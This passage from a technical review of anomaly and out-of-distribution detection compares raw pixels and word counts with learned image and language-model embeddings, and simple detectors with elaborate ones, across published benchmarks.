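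To measure the effect of the representation alone, an experiment should keep the detector fixed and change only its input. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, came close to this with density estimation. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of 100 random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. If $z$ is the code and $x$ the picture, the density of the picture is

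$$p(x) = p(z)\,\big|\det(J^\top J)\big|^{-1/2}$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the code. The second factor measures how far the generator spreads nearby codes apart in pixel space. Krusinga and colleagues generated many pictures, computed their densities, and trained a second network to estimate the density of any picture they gave it.

With the GAN trained on CIFAR photographs, this estimator assigned much higher likelihoods to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset than to the photographs. Among the photographs, it assigned higher likelihoods to those of tiny objects on plain blue backgrounds. Krusinga and colleagues then trained an estimator for $p(z)$ alone, which leaves out the second factor and so measures density in the space of codes. This reversed the order, and all 1,024 of the most likely images were CIFAR photographs, mostly with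 a clear object filling the frame. The least likely photographs included a car with its bonnet open and aeroplanes against a green sky.

The evidence consists of rankings and histograms, with no AUROC scores, and the second GAN had an extra training term that made its codes easier to recover from the images. Still, the result is consistent with the claim that density depends on how the data are represented.

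*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) compares four detectors more systematically, on three datasets. The kNN detector uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, and DTE-NP uses the average distance to the $k$ nearest. The other two, DDPM and DTE-C, use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. DDPM denoises an input and measures the distance between the result and the original, and DTE-C predicts how much noise separates the input from normal data. The table gives the average AUROC for each.

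| Dataset and input | kNN | DTE-NP | DTE-C | DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA, pixels | 75.4 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 57.9 |
| VisA, classifier embedding | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| VisA, self-supervised embedding | 83.7 | 83.4 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 51.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier embedding | 54.4 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, self-supervised embedding | 79.0 | 80.9 | 63.4 | 54.2 |
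| MNIST, pixels | 84.1 | 81.9 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| MNIST, classifier embedding | 76.9 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 60.6 |

VisA contains photographs of manufactured goods, some with small defects. In CIFAR-10 and MNIST, one category at a time is the anomaly and the other nine are normal, which is much harder than the reverse. The two neighbour rules give the clearest comparison between raw images and embeddings, because DTE-C needs a different network for each.

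The large gain on CIFAR-10, from 54.4 to 79.0, may come as much from the training images as from the absence of labels. The self-supervised encoder in that row had trained on CIFAR-10 itself, while all the other encoders had trained on ImageNet. On VisA, where both encoders had trained on ImageNet, they performed about equally well.

MNIST is the exception, with both neighbour rules doing better on pixels, by 7 points for kNN and 4 for DTE-NP. The study attributes this to the dataset's simplicity. The digits are centred, upright and white on black, so two handwritten 1s largely overlap, and pixel distance already measures differences in shape. The encoder, trained on colour photographs, has little irrelevant variation to remove and may lose some information about shape.

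Results on VisA also vary widely around the average from product to product. With kNN, the self-supervised embedding raised the AUROC from 65.7 to 98.0 for chewing gum but lowered it from 77.0 to 52.2 for one of the two macaroni sets. Pixels beat both embeddings on four of the twelve products.

### The 2020 nearest-neighbour result

Until about 2020, most researchers trained a new network on the normal images of each dataset. Bergman and colleagues showed that a much simpler method, nearest neighbours on the features of a frozen ImageNet classifier, worked better. On one-class CIFAR-10, it averaged 92.5, while a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal examples, averaged 62.0 on raw pixels. For cars, the support vector machine scored 51.3, hardly better than guessing, and the nearest-neighbour method scored 97.7.

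Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map all normal images close to a single point, averaged only 64.8. The benefit of passing images through a trained network therefore depends on what the network has learned. A follow-up paper, *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), replaced the final training stage of Deep SVDD with whitening, a linear rescaling that gives every direction the same variance, and got about the same result, 64.6.

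The comparison with the support vector machine changes the detector as well as the input, but the detector explains little of the gain. Bergman and colleagues also replaced all the reference vectors with their average and scored each image by its distance from that point, and this crude rule still reached 91.9.

The best earlier method came much closer to nearest neighbours on the frozen encoder. It trained a network to recognise how a normal image had been rotated or shifted, on the assumption that the network would make more mistakes on anomalies. It averaged 90.1 on CIFAR-10 and beat the nearest-neighbour method on horses and birds. But it needs many normal images. On flower photographs with only ten training images per species, it scored 65.9, compared with 93.9 for the nearest-neighbour method.

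Bergman and colleagues found that features from ImageNet also outperformed the rotation method on two kinds of pictures unlike those in ImageNet. The features scored 92.2 on aerial photographs, compared with 83.2 for the rotation method, and 82.9 on microscope images of white blood cells, compared with 60.5. The rotation method was at a disadvantage here because neither kind of image has a natural way up.

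Reiss and colleagues repeated both tests in *PANDA* and got 93.0 and 87.4, compared with 70.7 and 75.4 for the one-class support vector machine. The blood-cell figures are imprecise because that test has an average of only 62 images per category. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, the frozen encoder led the support vector machine by less than two points, 94.5 to 92.8. The clothing is centred on a plain background, much like the MNIST digits.

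*Set Features for Fine-grained Anomaly Detection* (2023) acknowledges a handful of datasets on which ImageNet pretraining fails. Reiss and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they concluded that they had seen no image task for which ImageNet features were unsuitable.

Small technical choices can also change the results a lot. For example, a 32-by-32 image must be enlarged before it enters an encoder built for 224-by-224 images. When Xiao and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on one-class CIFAR-100, copying pixels gave 80.7 and smooth cubic interpolation gave 92.6. Such choices may partly explain why other experiments with ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 found much smaller gains. In *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, for instance, kNN with one normal category scored 59.1 on pixels and 67.5 on embeddings.

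Later work has improved on the 2020 result. *PANDA* trains the ImageNet encoder further on the normal images to bring their vectors closer to a fixed centre $c$. The loss is the sum of $\lVert \psi(x)-c \rVert^2$ over the normal images $x$, where $\psi(x)$ is the encoder's output. The encoder can reduce this loss to zero by mapping every image, including anomalies, to $c$. To prevent this, *PANDA* either stops training early or penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task. This raised the CIFAR-10 average to 96.2. DINO then reached 97.1 without further training and 98.4 with it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses a harder test, in which all thousand ImageNet categories are normal, and reports 97.4 for the EVA02 encoder with the best of 21 detectors on a cleaned set of anomalies.

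### When normal images are of many kinds

The high scores on CIFAR-10 depend on having only one normal category. Images from one category form a compact region, so anything outside it is easy to detect. When Bergman and colleagues made nine categories normal and the tenth anomalous, without giving the detector category labels, the average score fell from 92.5 to 71.7. The normal images then cover much of the space, so an anomalous image of a cat lies close to many normal images of dogs.

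The number of normal categories only partly explains the difficulty, because detection suffers mainly when anomalies lie between or close to the normal groups. Xiao and colleagues treated all of CIFAR-10 as normal and drew the anomalies from other datasets. Their self-supervised encoder scored 98.3 on the house numbers from SVHN. With the same pair of datasets, the generative model Glow scored 8.3, far worse than guessing. On CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like CIFAR-10's, the encoder scored 81.7.

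*Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) found that an anomaly's nearest neighbours in the network's original features came from several normal categories. After further training on the normal data, the neighbours tended to come from one category and were less similar to the anomaly, which made the anomaly easier to detect.

Cluttered scenes are harder still. Reiss and colleagues (2022) used street and household photographs, treating vehicles as normal and bicycles as anomalies. DINO scored 61.5 on whole photographs and 73.4 when they were cropped to the object. A vector for a whole scene also encodes the road, the buildings and the passers-by, so it again includes variation that the detector needs to ignore.

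### Anomalies from the encoder's own training data

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain cats, dogs, ships and lorries. When a detector that uses an ImageNet encoder flags a cat among ships, the encoder has already trained on thousands of cats, so the test may show little about truly new anomalies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the general problem that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* switched encoders for one test because the ImageNet labels included the exact categories it was testing.

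The encoder can be trained without labels. The one that scored 93.8 for Xiao and colleagues was, although its training images included the anomalous categories. Those images are also unnecessary when there is enough normal data. CSI, a contrastive method that trains only on the normal images, reached 94.3 on one-class CIFAR-10, above the 2020 result, but it needs a long training run for each new dataset.

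Two experiments directly changed the overlap between pretraining and test data. *OpenPatch* (2023), which uses three-dimensional scans of objects, removed every pretraining category that matched or was related to a test category. Performance fell slightly, and the smaller training set could explain most of the drop. *ADPretrain* (2025), which uses industrial photographs, pretrained on the test benchmark itself. This brought no significant improvement over pretraining on different products. Neither experiment used everyday photographs, so they support the CIFAR-10 results only indirectly.

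Anomalies from categories that the encoder saw in pretraining can even be harder to detect. Miyai and colleagues tested this with anomalies from ImageNet categories and encoders pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier for the normal categories on top of each frozen encoder, and flagged images when the classifier's highest predicted probability was low. With CIFAR-100 as normal, this scored 80.0 for a ResNet-50 trained with labels but 49.2 for MoCo v2, a self-supervised encoder with the same architecture. They attribute the gap to self-supervised training grouping images less tightly. Some of the scattered anomalies land in regions that the classifier confidently assigns to a normal category, even if no normal image is nearby.

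They then dropped the classifier and measured the distance to the nearest normal images in the same frozen features. MoCo v2's score rose from 49.2 to 100.0. Part of that perfect score may come from image quality, since CIFAR pictures enlarged from 32 pixels look blurred compared with ImageNet photographs. But the method also worked when the normal data was Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs of objects. MoCo v2's score rose from 85.4 to 96.4, and all seven encoders scored between 96 and 99.

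A detector may or may not find a category that its encoder was trained on. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024), cranes and jeeps from ImageNet, which the encoder had trained on, gave worse results than CIFAR-10 categories.

Overlap with the reference set is more harmful because it is a form of contamination. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6, worse than guessing, when the "anomalous" class had been in both the model's training data and the detector's reference set. The AUROC rose to 91.1 when the class was absent from both.

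## Does the same hold for text and language-model embeddings?

Learned representations help with text too, most clearly when the anomalies are about a different subject from the rest of the collection. They are less reliable when the anomalies differ in tone, such as hostile posts among polite ones. A detector that examines individual words can do better when the anomaly is unusual spelling, formatting or a single strange word. The evidence is less direct than for images, because most benchmarks compare embeddings with one another rather than with word counts.

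### From word counts to language-model embeddings

A plain count vector gives "the" and "refund" the same weight. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives rare words more:

$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number of texts that contain $t$. In a set of 10,000 film reviews, one occurrence of a word has a weight of 0 if the word appears in every review, 0.69 if it appears in half of them, and 6.9 if it appears in only ten. TF-IDF can therefore reflect the use of unusual words, or of common words unusually often. Like plain counts, it does not capture word order or synonyms.

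Detectors of this kind go back at least to 2001, when Manevitz and Yousef ran one-class support vector machines on several kinds of word-count vectors, according to *DATE* (2021). Some methods used no distances. *Using temporal IDF for efficient novelty detection in text streams* (2014) measured how new a document was by the rarity of its words alone, and gradually reduced the weight of old counts as the stream went on.

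Static word vectors, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, came next. Training on a large body of text gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so "film" and "movie" are close together, and a paraphrase lies near the original. But "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, and an average of static vectors still ignores word order. A random string has no vector, so programs usually skip it.

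BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in hidden words, produces contextual vectors. The vector for "bank" depends on the sentence it appears in, so word sense and word order both affect it. BERT also splits unknown words into smaller pieces, so even gibberish gets a vector.

Large language models also produce contextual vectors, but training them to predict the next token does not by itself make the distance between two whole texts meaningful. Developers therefore often train them further with a contrastive loss like the one for photographs. They can make the two "copies" without labels by passing the same text through the network twice, switching off different random parts of the network each time, or they can use labeled pairs of different texts with related content.

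### One odd word in a long text

Pooling combines a text's token vectors into one. Barkley and colleagues use the plain mean. Another common choice is the vector of the last token, which is usually an end-of-text marker. In an ordinary generative model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last depends on the whole text. A weighted mean is a compromise that gives more weight to some tokens, typically the later ones.

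Averaging can hide a single odd word. Suppose one of $T$ tokens has a vector shifted by $\delta$ in some direction, and the tokens otherwise vary independently in that direction with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift moves the mean by $\delta/T$, while the mean's ordinary variation is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{\delta/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

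A token ten standard deviations from the average token moves the mean of a 10-token message by 3.2 of the mean's own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. In a 400-token review, it moves the mean by only 0.5 of these standard deviations. Detection is probably harder in real texts, because differences in subject do not average out as the texts get longer. In a contextual model, though, an odd word also changes the vectors of the words around it, which makes it easier to detect.

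An alternative is to score every word and combine the scores. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining them. For detecting spam among text messages, the average word score gave an AUROC of 79.7 and the highest word score gave 89.5. On texts with grammatical errors, the average did better, with 75.8 against 70.6 for the maximum. The maximum picks out the one strange word in a spam message, but it reacts just as strongly to one harmless odd word in a normal text.

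### Comparing encoders from GloVe to large language models

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) is the broadest comparison of text encoders. It turns eight public text collections into twelve detection tasks, for example by treating psychology abstracts as normal and abstracts from other sciences as anomalies. The reference sets contain only normal texts. The paper combines 33 embeddings of each text with ten detectors. Each figure below is an average over the ten detectors, and the third column also averages over the twelve tasks.

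| Encoder | Pooling | All tasks | Reuters news | SMS spam | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | mean | 66.1 | 76.3 | 40.3 | 47.0 |
| BERT | mean | 67.7 | 80.3 | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA-2, before contrastive training | mean | 62.7 | 61.2 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive without labels | mean | 73.9 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive without labels | last token | 79.8 | 92.5 | 79.8 | 48.2 |
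| LLaMA-3, contrastive with labels | mean | 80.8 | 92.2 | 86.6 | 50.6 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | built in | 77.7 | 92.1 | 65.4 | 54.8 |

Size alone did not help. Before contrastive training, LLaMA-2, with seven billion parameters, did worse on average than GloVe, a 2014 method that does not use context. Contrastive training without labels then raised LLaMA-2's average by 11 points with mean pooling and 19 with the last token.

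For six of the nine adapted language models, the last token's embedding gave a higher average score than the mean of all token embeddings. On SMS spam it was better for all nine, sometimes by a wide margin. With one version of Mistral, the last token scored 83.7 and the mean 65.4. Part of the reason may be that averaging dilutes the useful signal, but this effect should be stronger in longer texts, and on IMDB's long reviews the mean did about as well as the last token.

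As with photographs, detection was harder when the normal data included many kinds. In one task, the normal texts came from 19 internet discussion groups and the anomalies were advertisements from a twentieth group. No embedding averaged more than 72 on this task. When the normal texts were Wikipedia entries of a single type, the best embeddings averaged between 91 and 98.

Xiao and Fan also found that deep detectors, which train a neural network on the embeddings, had no advantage over simple ones. With the best embedding for each task, nearest neighbours averaged 90.7, the one-class support vector machine 89.7, an autoencoder 89.5 and Deep SVDD 85.0. The autoencoder compresses each vector, reconstructs it and measures the error. These figures overstate the performance of all the methods, because choosing the best embedding requires knowing which texts are anomalous. Averaged over all the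 embeddings, the autoencoder was slightly ahead of nearest neighbours, 78.9 to 77.7. *Using locally learnt word representations for better textual anomaly detection* (2024) had similarly found that a one-class support vector machine with well-chosen embeddings can match or beat deep text detectors.

Every encoder scores close to chance in the IMDB column. Favourable reviews count as normal here and unfavourable ones as anomalies, but both kinds are about plots, actors and directors. Prompting a language model worked better in a smaller test, where Xiao and Fan gave Mistral 100 normal reviews in its prompt and asked it to rate how abnormal others were. This scored 73.1, compared with 54.7 for nearest neighbours on a Mistral embedding. The embedding may well contain a review's sentiment, but if sentiment accounts for little of the distance between reviews, a distance score will mostly reflect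 other differences. Over all twelve tasks, however, prompting averaged 55.9 and the embedding 79.2.

### Two-step and end-to-end detectors

All the methods in the table first compute an embedding and then run a detector on it. An end-to-end method goes from raw text to score in a single system. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three end-to-end methods with eight ordinary detectors run on embeddings from BERT and from OpenAI. Anomalies made up 3 to 6% of each of the eight datasets, and the detectors were trained only on normal texts.

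With OpenAI's embeddings, a two-step method performed best on six of the eight datasets. On five of those six, the best method was LUNAR, a detector that trains a small network on each point's distances to its neighbours. On short messages sorted by emotion, LUNAR scored 93.3, compared with 62.9 for the best end-to-end method, so two-step methods can sometimes detect differences in tone.

Li and colleagues conclude that two-step methods with transformer embeddings "consistently outperform" end-to-end ones, but their results support this only for OpenAI's embeddings. On six of the eight datasets, the best end-to-end method beat all eight two-step methods when those used BERT's embeddings. The advantage thus comes more from a good embedding than from the two-step design.

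### Compact spam and scattered hate speech

Both of these benchmarks use clean reference sets. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead left the anomalies in the data, as a developer with an unchecked training set would have to. It tested eight detectors on eight embeddings of six collections, in which about 3 or 4% of the texts were spam, fake news or abusive posts. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed spam in compact clusters and hate speech scattered among normal posts. Such plots distort distances, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the detectors' scores are largely consistent with them.

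A nearest-neighbour detector can miss anomalies that form a compact cluster. The SMS collection had 144 spam messages among 4,969. With OpenAI's largest embedding model, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 17.0 on it, far worse than guessing, and it scored below 50 with all eight embeddings. As with the near-identical planted images, $k$ was probably too small. The software uses five neighbours by default, far fewer than the number of spam messages in a tight cluster. Legitimate messages cover many topics and lie further apart.

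A detector called ECOD, which doesn't use neighbours, did much better. It measures how far each coordinate of a message's vector falls into the tails of that coordinate's distribution, so it can detect even a tightly packed cluster if the cluster lies in the tails. With another OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, ECOD scored 88.2 on the SMS messages and nearest neighbours scored 32.1. Cao and colleagues nonetheless recommend nearest neighbours for spam. That fits their email results, where nearest neighbours scored 88.7 with the same embedding, but not their SMS results.

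Removing the spam from the reference set mostly solves the problem. When Xiao and Fan used only legitimate messages for comparison, nearest neighbours averaged 74.6 on SMS spam across all embeddings and reached 94.6 with the best one. But the scores with GloVe and BERT were still only 35.4 and 33.4, so the clustering cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps messages between friends vary so much that a new one often lies further from the reference messages than a formulaic advertisement does. This would resemble the house numbers that looked more normal than the training photographs.

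Hate speech, however, is hard to detect. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, detectors rarely scored above 60 on either of the two collections of abusive posts. One post labelled offensive calls the #metoo movement racist, but its embedding lies in the middle of the normal posts. An abusive post shares slang and often most of its words with harmless posts on the same subject, so both its near and its more distant neighbours are normal.

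Distance-based detection can therefore fail on clustered or scattered anomalies, and the two failures need different remedies. Clustered anomalies are easier to detect with a clean reference set, a $k$ larger than the cluster, or a rule that does not depend on neighbours. None of these helps with scattered anomalies, because distance contains too little information about what makes them anomalous. Detecting them requires a representation in which abuse affects distance more, or some labelled examples.

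### Word counts and embeddings on the same data

None of these three benchmarks includes word counts. The simplest representation in any of them is GloVe, which is already learned, so the gain from GloVe to a large language model does not correspond to the gain from pixels to a trained network.

Xu, Gábor and colleagues (2023) did make the direct comparison in *Comparative Analysis of Anomaly Detection Algorithms in Text Data*. They ran 22 detectors on 17 text collections in English, French and Chinese, each with 10% anomalies. They represented the texts by TF-IDF and by several versions of Sentence-BERT, a BERT model trained further to place sentences of similar meaning close together. TF-IDF gave fairly stable results, but its best scores were noticeably lower than Sentence-BERT's.

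This only weakly supports the case for embeddings. Xu and colleagues show the difference in a box plot and give no average for TF-IDF, so the size of the gain is unclear. The plot also combines all the detectors, including some trained on labelled anomalies. Those averaged 72.1, compared with 53.9 for the detectors without labels. Sentence-BERT's higher top scores may therefore come mostly from detectors that a developer without labelled anomalies could not use.

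Sentence-BERT did not always work either. The median score for its Chinese versions was 46.4, worse than guessing, possibly because two of the three Chinese collections were of offensive language. Over all representations, the median was 76.8 for collections with a foreign topic and 47.4 for hate speech. Running the same detectors on word counts and on current language-model embeddings, as in the table for pixels and image embeddings, would answer the question better than any of these benchmarks.

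Another uncertainty is what the encoders trained on. Collections such as IMDB and Reuters have been public for years, so large language models have probably trained on many of the test texts. *Using locally learnt word representations for better textual anomaly detection* points out that nobody had studied how pretraining data affects anomaly detection in text.

### Spelling, formatting and rare words

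"The film was dull" and "Teh film was dulll" have similar embeddings. This is usually useful, but it makes misspellings harder to detect when they are the anomaly.

Qian and colleagues tested this with a detector that scores each word in two ways. One score measures how badly a network trained on normal texts reconstructs the word's BERT vector. The other is the Mahalanobis distance on 16 simple features. Ten come from the spelling alone, such as the word's length, its share of digits and capitals, and how often characters repeat. The other six compare the word's embedding with those of its neighbours.

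At finding words with grammatical errors, the simple features scored 94.4 and the BERT reconstruction scored 57.5. Combining the two scored 87.4, worse than the simple features alone. In reviews where the anomalies were negative words, the reconstruction did better, scoring 90.8 against 78.9 for the simple features. Both did well on spam, where the reconstruction scored 98.6 and the simple features 95.0, which suggests that spam is unusual in both wording and form.

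Li and colleagues also found that a word-by-word method did best on spam. DATE, one of the end-to-end detectors they tested, trains a transformer on normal texts to recognise where a program has replaced words, then scores new texts token by token. It scored 94.0 on SMS spam, compared with 71.9 for LUNAR on OpenAI's embeddings, and also came first on email spam, with 97.0 to 93.4. DATE also learns a representation, so these results are evidence against pooling a text into one vector, not against learned representations.

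Li and colleagues suggest that DATE does well on short texts with telltale words, such as premium-rate phone numbers and "txt". That explanation fits the SMS messages but not the emails, which are long and have few such words. It also doesn't explain why LUNAR did best on the emotion messages, which are as short as the SMS messages and have more telltale words. The SMS result may not be robust, since Xiao and Fan got only 72.9 for DATE on SMS spam, while several pooled language-model embeddings averaged over 90 in the same tests.

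Surface features could also work better for detecting rare-word triggers, though none of these benchmarks includes any. Suppose an attacker adds a made-up word to ten of 10,000 reviews. Its TF-IDF weight is 6.9, ten times that of "film", so it adds a hundred times as much to a squared distance. A pooled embedding of a long review might barely change. But if the attacker adds the word to 100 reviews, its weight falls to 4.6, the same as any ordinary word found in 1% of reviews.

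Many programs also take their vocabulary from a clean reference set and ignore unknown words, which removes a made-up trigger word before the detector runs. If the trigger is a common phrase instead, its individual words have low weights, and TF-IDF doesn't record that they occur together.

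## Does the choice of representation matter more than the choice of detector?

The choice of representation usually matters more than the choice of detector when the anomalies are new kinds of object or topic. A simple detector and an elaborate one can score very differently on a weak encoder, but they score almost the same on the strongest recent encoders. The choice of detector matters more for anomalies in finer details, such as facial expressions, because a vector can contain such a detail even though it hardly affects the distances between vectors.

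Mai, Davies and Griffin (2021), in *Brittle Features May Help Anomaly Detection*, concluded that the representation matters more. They ran two detectors, Mahalanobis distance and knowledge distillation, on the same image representations. Knowledge distillation trains a second network to reproduce the frozen encoder's vectors for normal images, then scores a new image by how much the two networks' outputs differ. On one-class CIFAR-10, the two detectors' performance had a correlation of 0.985 across representations, so an encoder that worked well with one nearly always worked well with the other.

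Their X-ray images of parcels, some with a hidden firearm, were an exception. With an encoder trained to recognise how an X-ray had been rotated, distillation reached an AUROC of 96.4, while the Mahalanobis distance reached only 60.1. The Mahalanobis distance scored higher, 71.9, with a network that had random weights.

### A simple and an elaborate detector on the same encoders

Barkley and colleagues tested the question on a larger scale in 2026, with 59 pairings of an encoder and a detection task, 51 for images and 8 for text. The encoders were frozen, and neither of their two detectors used labels. The first was the Mahalanobis distance. The second, ReSCOPED, examines the density around each vector. It trains a small diffusion model on the normal vectors to estimate $s(z)$, the gradient of the log density at $z$, and computes

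$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla s(z)}$$

The denominator measures how sharply the log density curves downwards. For a standard Gaussian distribution with $d$ coordinates, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2/d$. $T$ is about 1 in the thin shell that contains almost all samples, and 0 at the centre. ReSCOPED flags vectors whose $T$ is rare among normal vectors, whether high or low, so it resembles the typicality test but works on single images.

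The first image tests used six pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-10 or celebrity faces as the normal data. Barkley and colleagues shrank all the images to the same resolution so that blur would not reveal which ones were anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3-L, the largest encoder they tested in the DINOv3 family, averaged 99.1, while the likelihood from a diffusion model that works on pixels averaged 48.2.

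That contrast exaggerates the benefit of the encoder. The best pixel-based method, DoSE, averaged 90.4. The contrast also leaves out three pairs in which house numbers are the normal data. The diffusion likelihood scored at least 99 on those three and averaged 65.2 over all nine.

A fairer comparison keeps the statistic $T$ and changes only the representation. The average score was 85.2 on pixels and 98.8 on DINOv3-L vectors. The gain was largest with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, where the score rose from 47.7 to 96.9. Switching from ReSCOPED to the Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3-L changed the average by only 0.3. On pixels, the averages of the ten methods ranged from 36.8 to 90.4, so the choice of detector matters a lot when the representation is poor.

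Two detectors that score near 100 must nearly agree, so Barkley and colleagues added a harder test. The normal images came from 200 ImageNet categories, and the anomalies were similar-looking images from other categories, taken from two collections, SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Encoder | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 70.7 | 61.4 | 9.3 |
| DINOv3-B | 79.7 | 83.4 | 3.7 |
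| DINOv3-L | 88.7 | 88.2 | 0.5 |

Moving from the smallest encoder to the largest added 18 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 27 for ReSCOPED, while the choice of detector made a difference of at most 9.3 points. The better detector also changed from one encoder size to the next, so a developer could not have picked it in advance.

A larger or newer encoder can be worse at detecting some anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the Mahalanobis score fell slightly from 99.7 to 98.3 as the DINOv3 encoder got larger. Replacing DINOv2 with a DINOv3 encoder of the same size raised the score on house numbers from 82.9 to 99.0, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 95.2 to 92.3.

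### Larger language models on two text tasks

Barkley and colleagues used two text collections. In CLINC150, the normal texts are requests that a virtual assistant can handle, and the anomalies are requests outside its scope. In SST, the normal texts are sentences from film reviews, and the anomalies come from other collections.

| Encoder | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
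|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

The results on CLINC150 follow the same pattern as those on images. The Mahalanobis score rises by 11 points from BERT to Qwen3-4B, while the two detectors never differ by more than 2.4 points. Qwen3-4B also does better than a BERT model trained further on the normal requests, which reached 82.1.

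On SST, the choice of detector mattered more. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 93.4 and 96.5 with every encoder, and did best with BERT, the oldest of them. ReSCOPED scored 16 points lower with BERT and 17.5 lower with the smallest Qwen3 model, and the gap closed only with the largest Qwen3 model. The best result on this task, 98.1, came from training BERT further.

There is therefore good evidence that these two detectors perform similarly with strong encoders on these kinds of anomaly. Barkley and colleagues say that other detectors and harder anomalies need testing.

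### Facial expressions and other details that distance misses

In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss and colleagues warned in 2023 that richer representations would not keep improving detection. In their mathematical model, a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ with added irrelevant coordinates. They also ran experiments on images of cars seen from different directions, posed portraits and photographs of celebrities.

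In each test, one value of one attribute was normal, such as a happy expression, and all other values were anomalous. Two methods scored the images using the same frozen vectors: the usual nearest-neighbour rule and a linear classifier trained on labelled normal and anomalous images. These are the results for the self-supervised encoder DINO.

| What makes an image anomalous | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier |
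|---|---|---|
| Car: model | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Car: horizontal rotation | 91.1 | 97.3 |
| Car: elevation | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Portrait: identity | 100 | 100 |
| Portrait: head angle | 99.9 | 100 |
| Portrait: expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Celebrity: hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Celebrity: hair style | 55.3 | 84.6 |
| Celebrity: beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

The linear classifier trains on labelled anomalies, which gives it an unfair advantage over nearest neighbours. But its score of 89.2 on expressions shows that the vectors contain much of the information needed to tell expressions apart. The classifier can give weight to the directions in which expressions differ and ignore the rest, whereas in a nearest-neighbour distance, differences in identity or head angle outweigh differences in expression.

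Changing the encoder barely helped. Across the five methods they compared, nearest neighbours scored between 53.8 and 60.0 on expressions.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) gives the example of birds with very long beaks. The ideal representation for finding them would contain only beak length, but nobody knows beforehand that beaks will matter.

Knowing the relevant attribute helps, but a wrong guess can make detection worse. Reiss and colleagues further trained an ImageNet encoder to classify normal images by one attribute, then ran nearest neighbours on its vectors. When one facial expression was anomalous and the others were normal, the encoder scored 54.7 without this training, 70.8 after training on expressions, and 55.3 after training on identities. When one person's identity was the anomaly, the score fell from 97.5 without further training to 72.8 after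 training on head angles.

These image experiments support the narrow claim that a good general encoder can leave some anomalies almost undetectable by distance. They do not show that a richer representation is worse. DINO, which used a larger network than the ImageNet encoder, did slightly better on expressions (60.0 against 57.2) and on the celebrity photographs (an average of 58.1 against 56.3). The decline with added attributes appeared only in the mathematical model and in the small set of medical records.

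### When training removes what the detector needs

A network can also discard useful information. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Such a network can tell tissue types apart without recording that the image is a slide, so its vector for a handwritten digit may look like the vector for some kind of tissue.

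Their theorem divides an image's features into domain features $x_d$, which distinguish slides from other images, and independent class features $x_y$, which distinguish one tissue from another. Ideal training finds a representation $z$ that is sufficient to predict the class $y$ and minimises

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between compression and accuracy. Keeping domain features increases the first term but does nothing for the second, because every training image has the same domain. The minimum therefore has $I(x_d;z) = 0$, so the vector contains no information about the domain.

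To test this, Yang and colleagues held out a third of the classes in each of 11 single-domain datasets, including butterflies, playing cards and satellite images. The held-out classes served as anomalies from the same domain, and other datasets, such as digits and house numbers, supplied images from outside it. The table gives the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies, averaged over ten of the datasets. The average excludes the eleventh, a set of rock photographs on which results were unusually poor.

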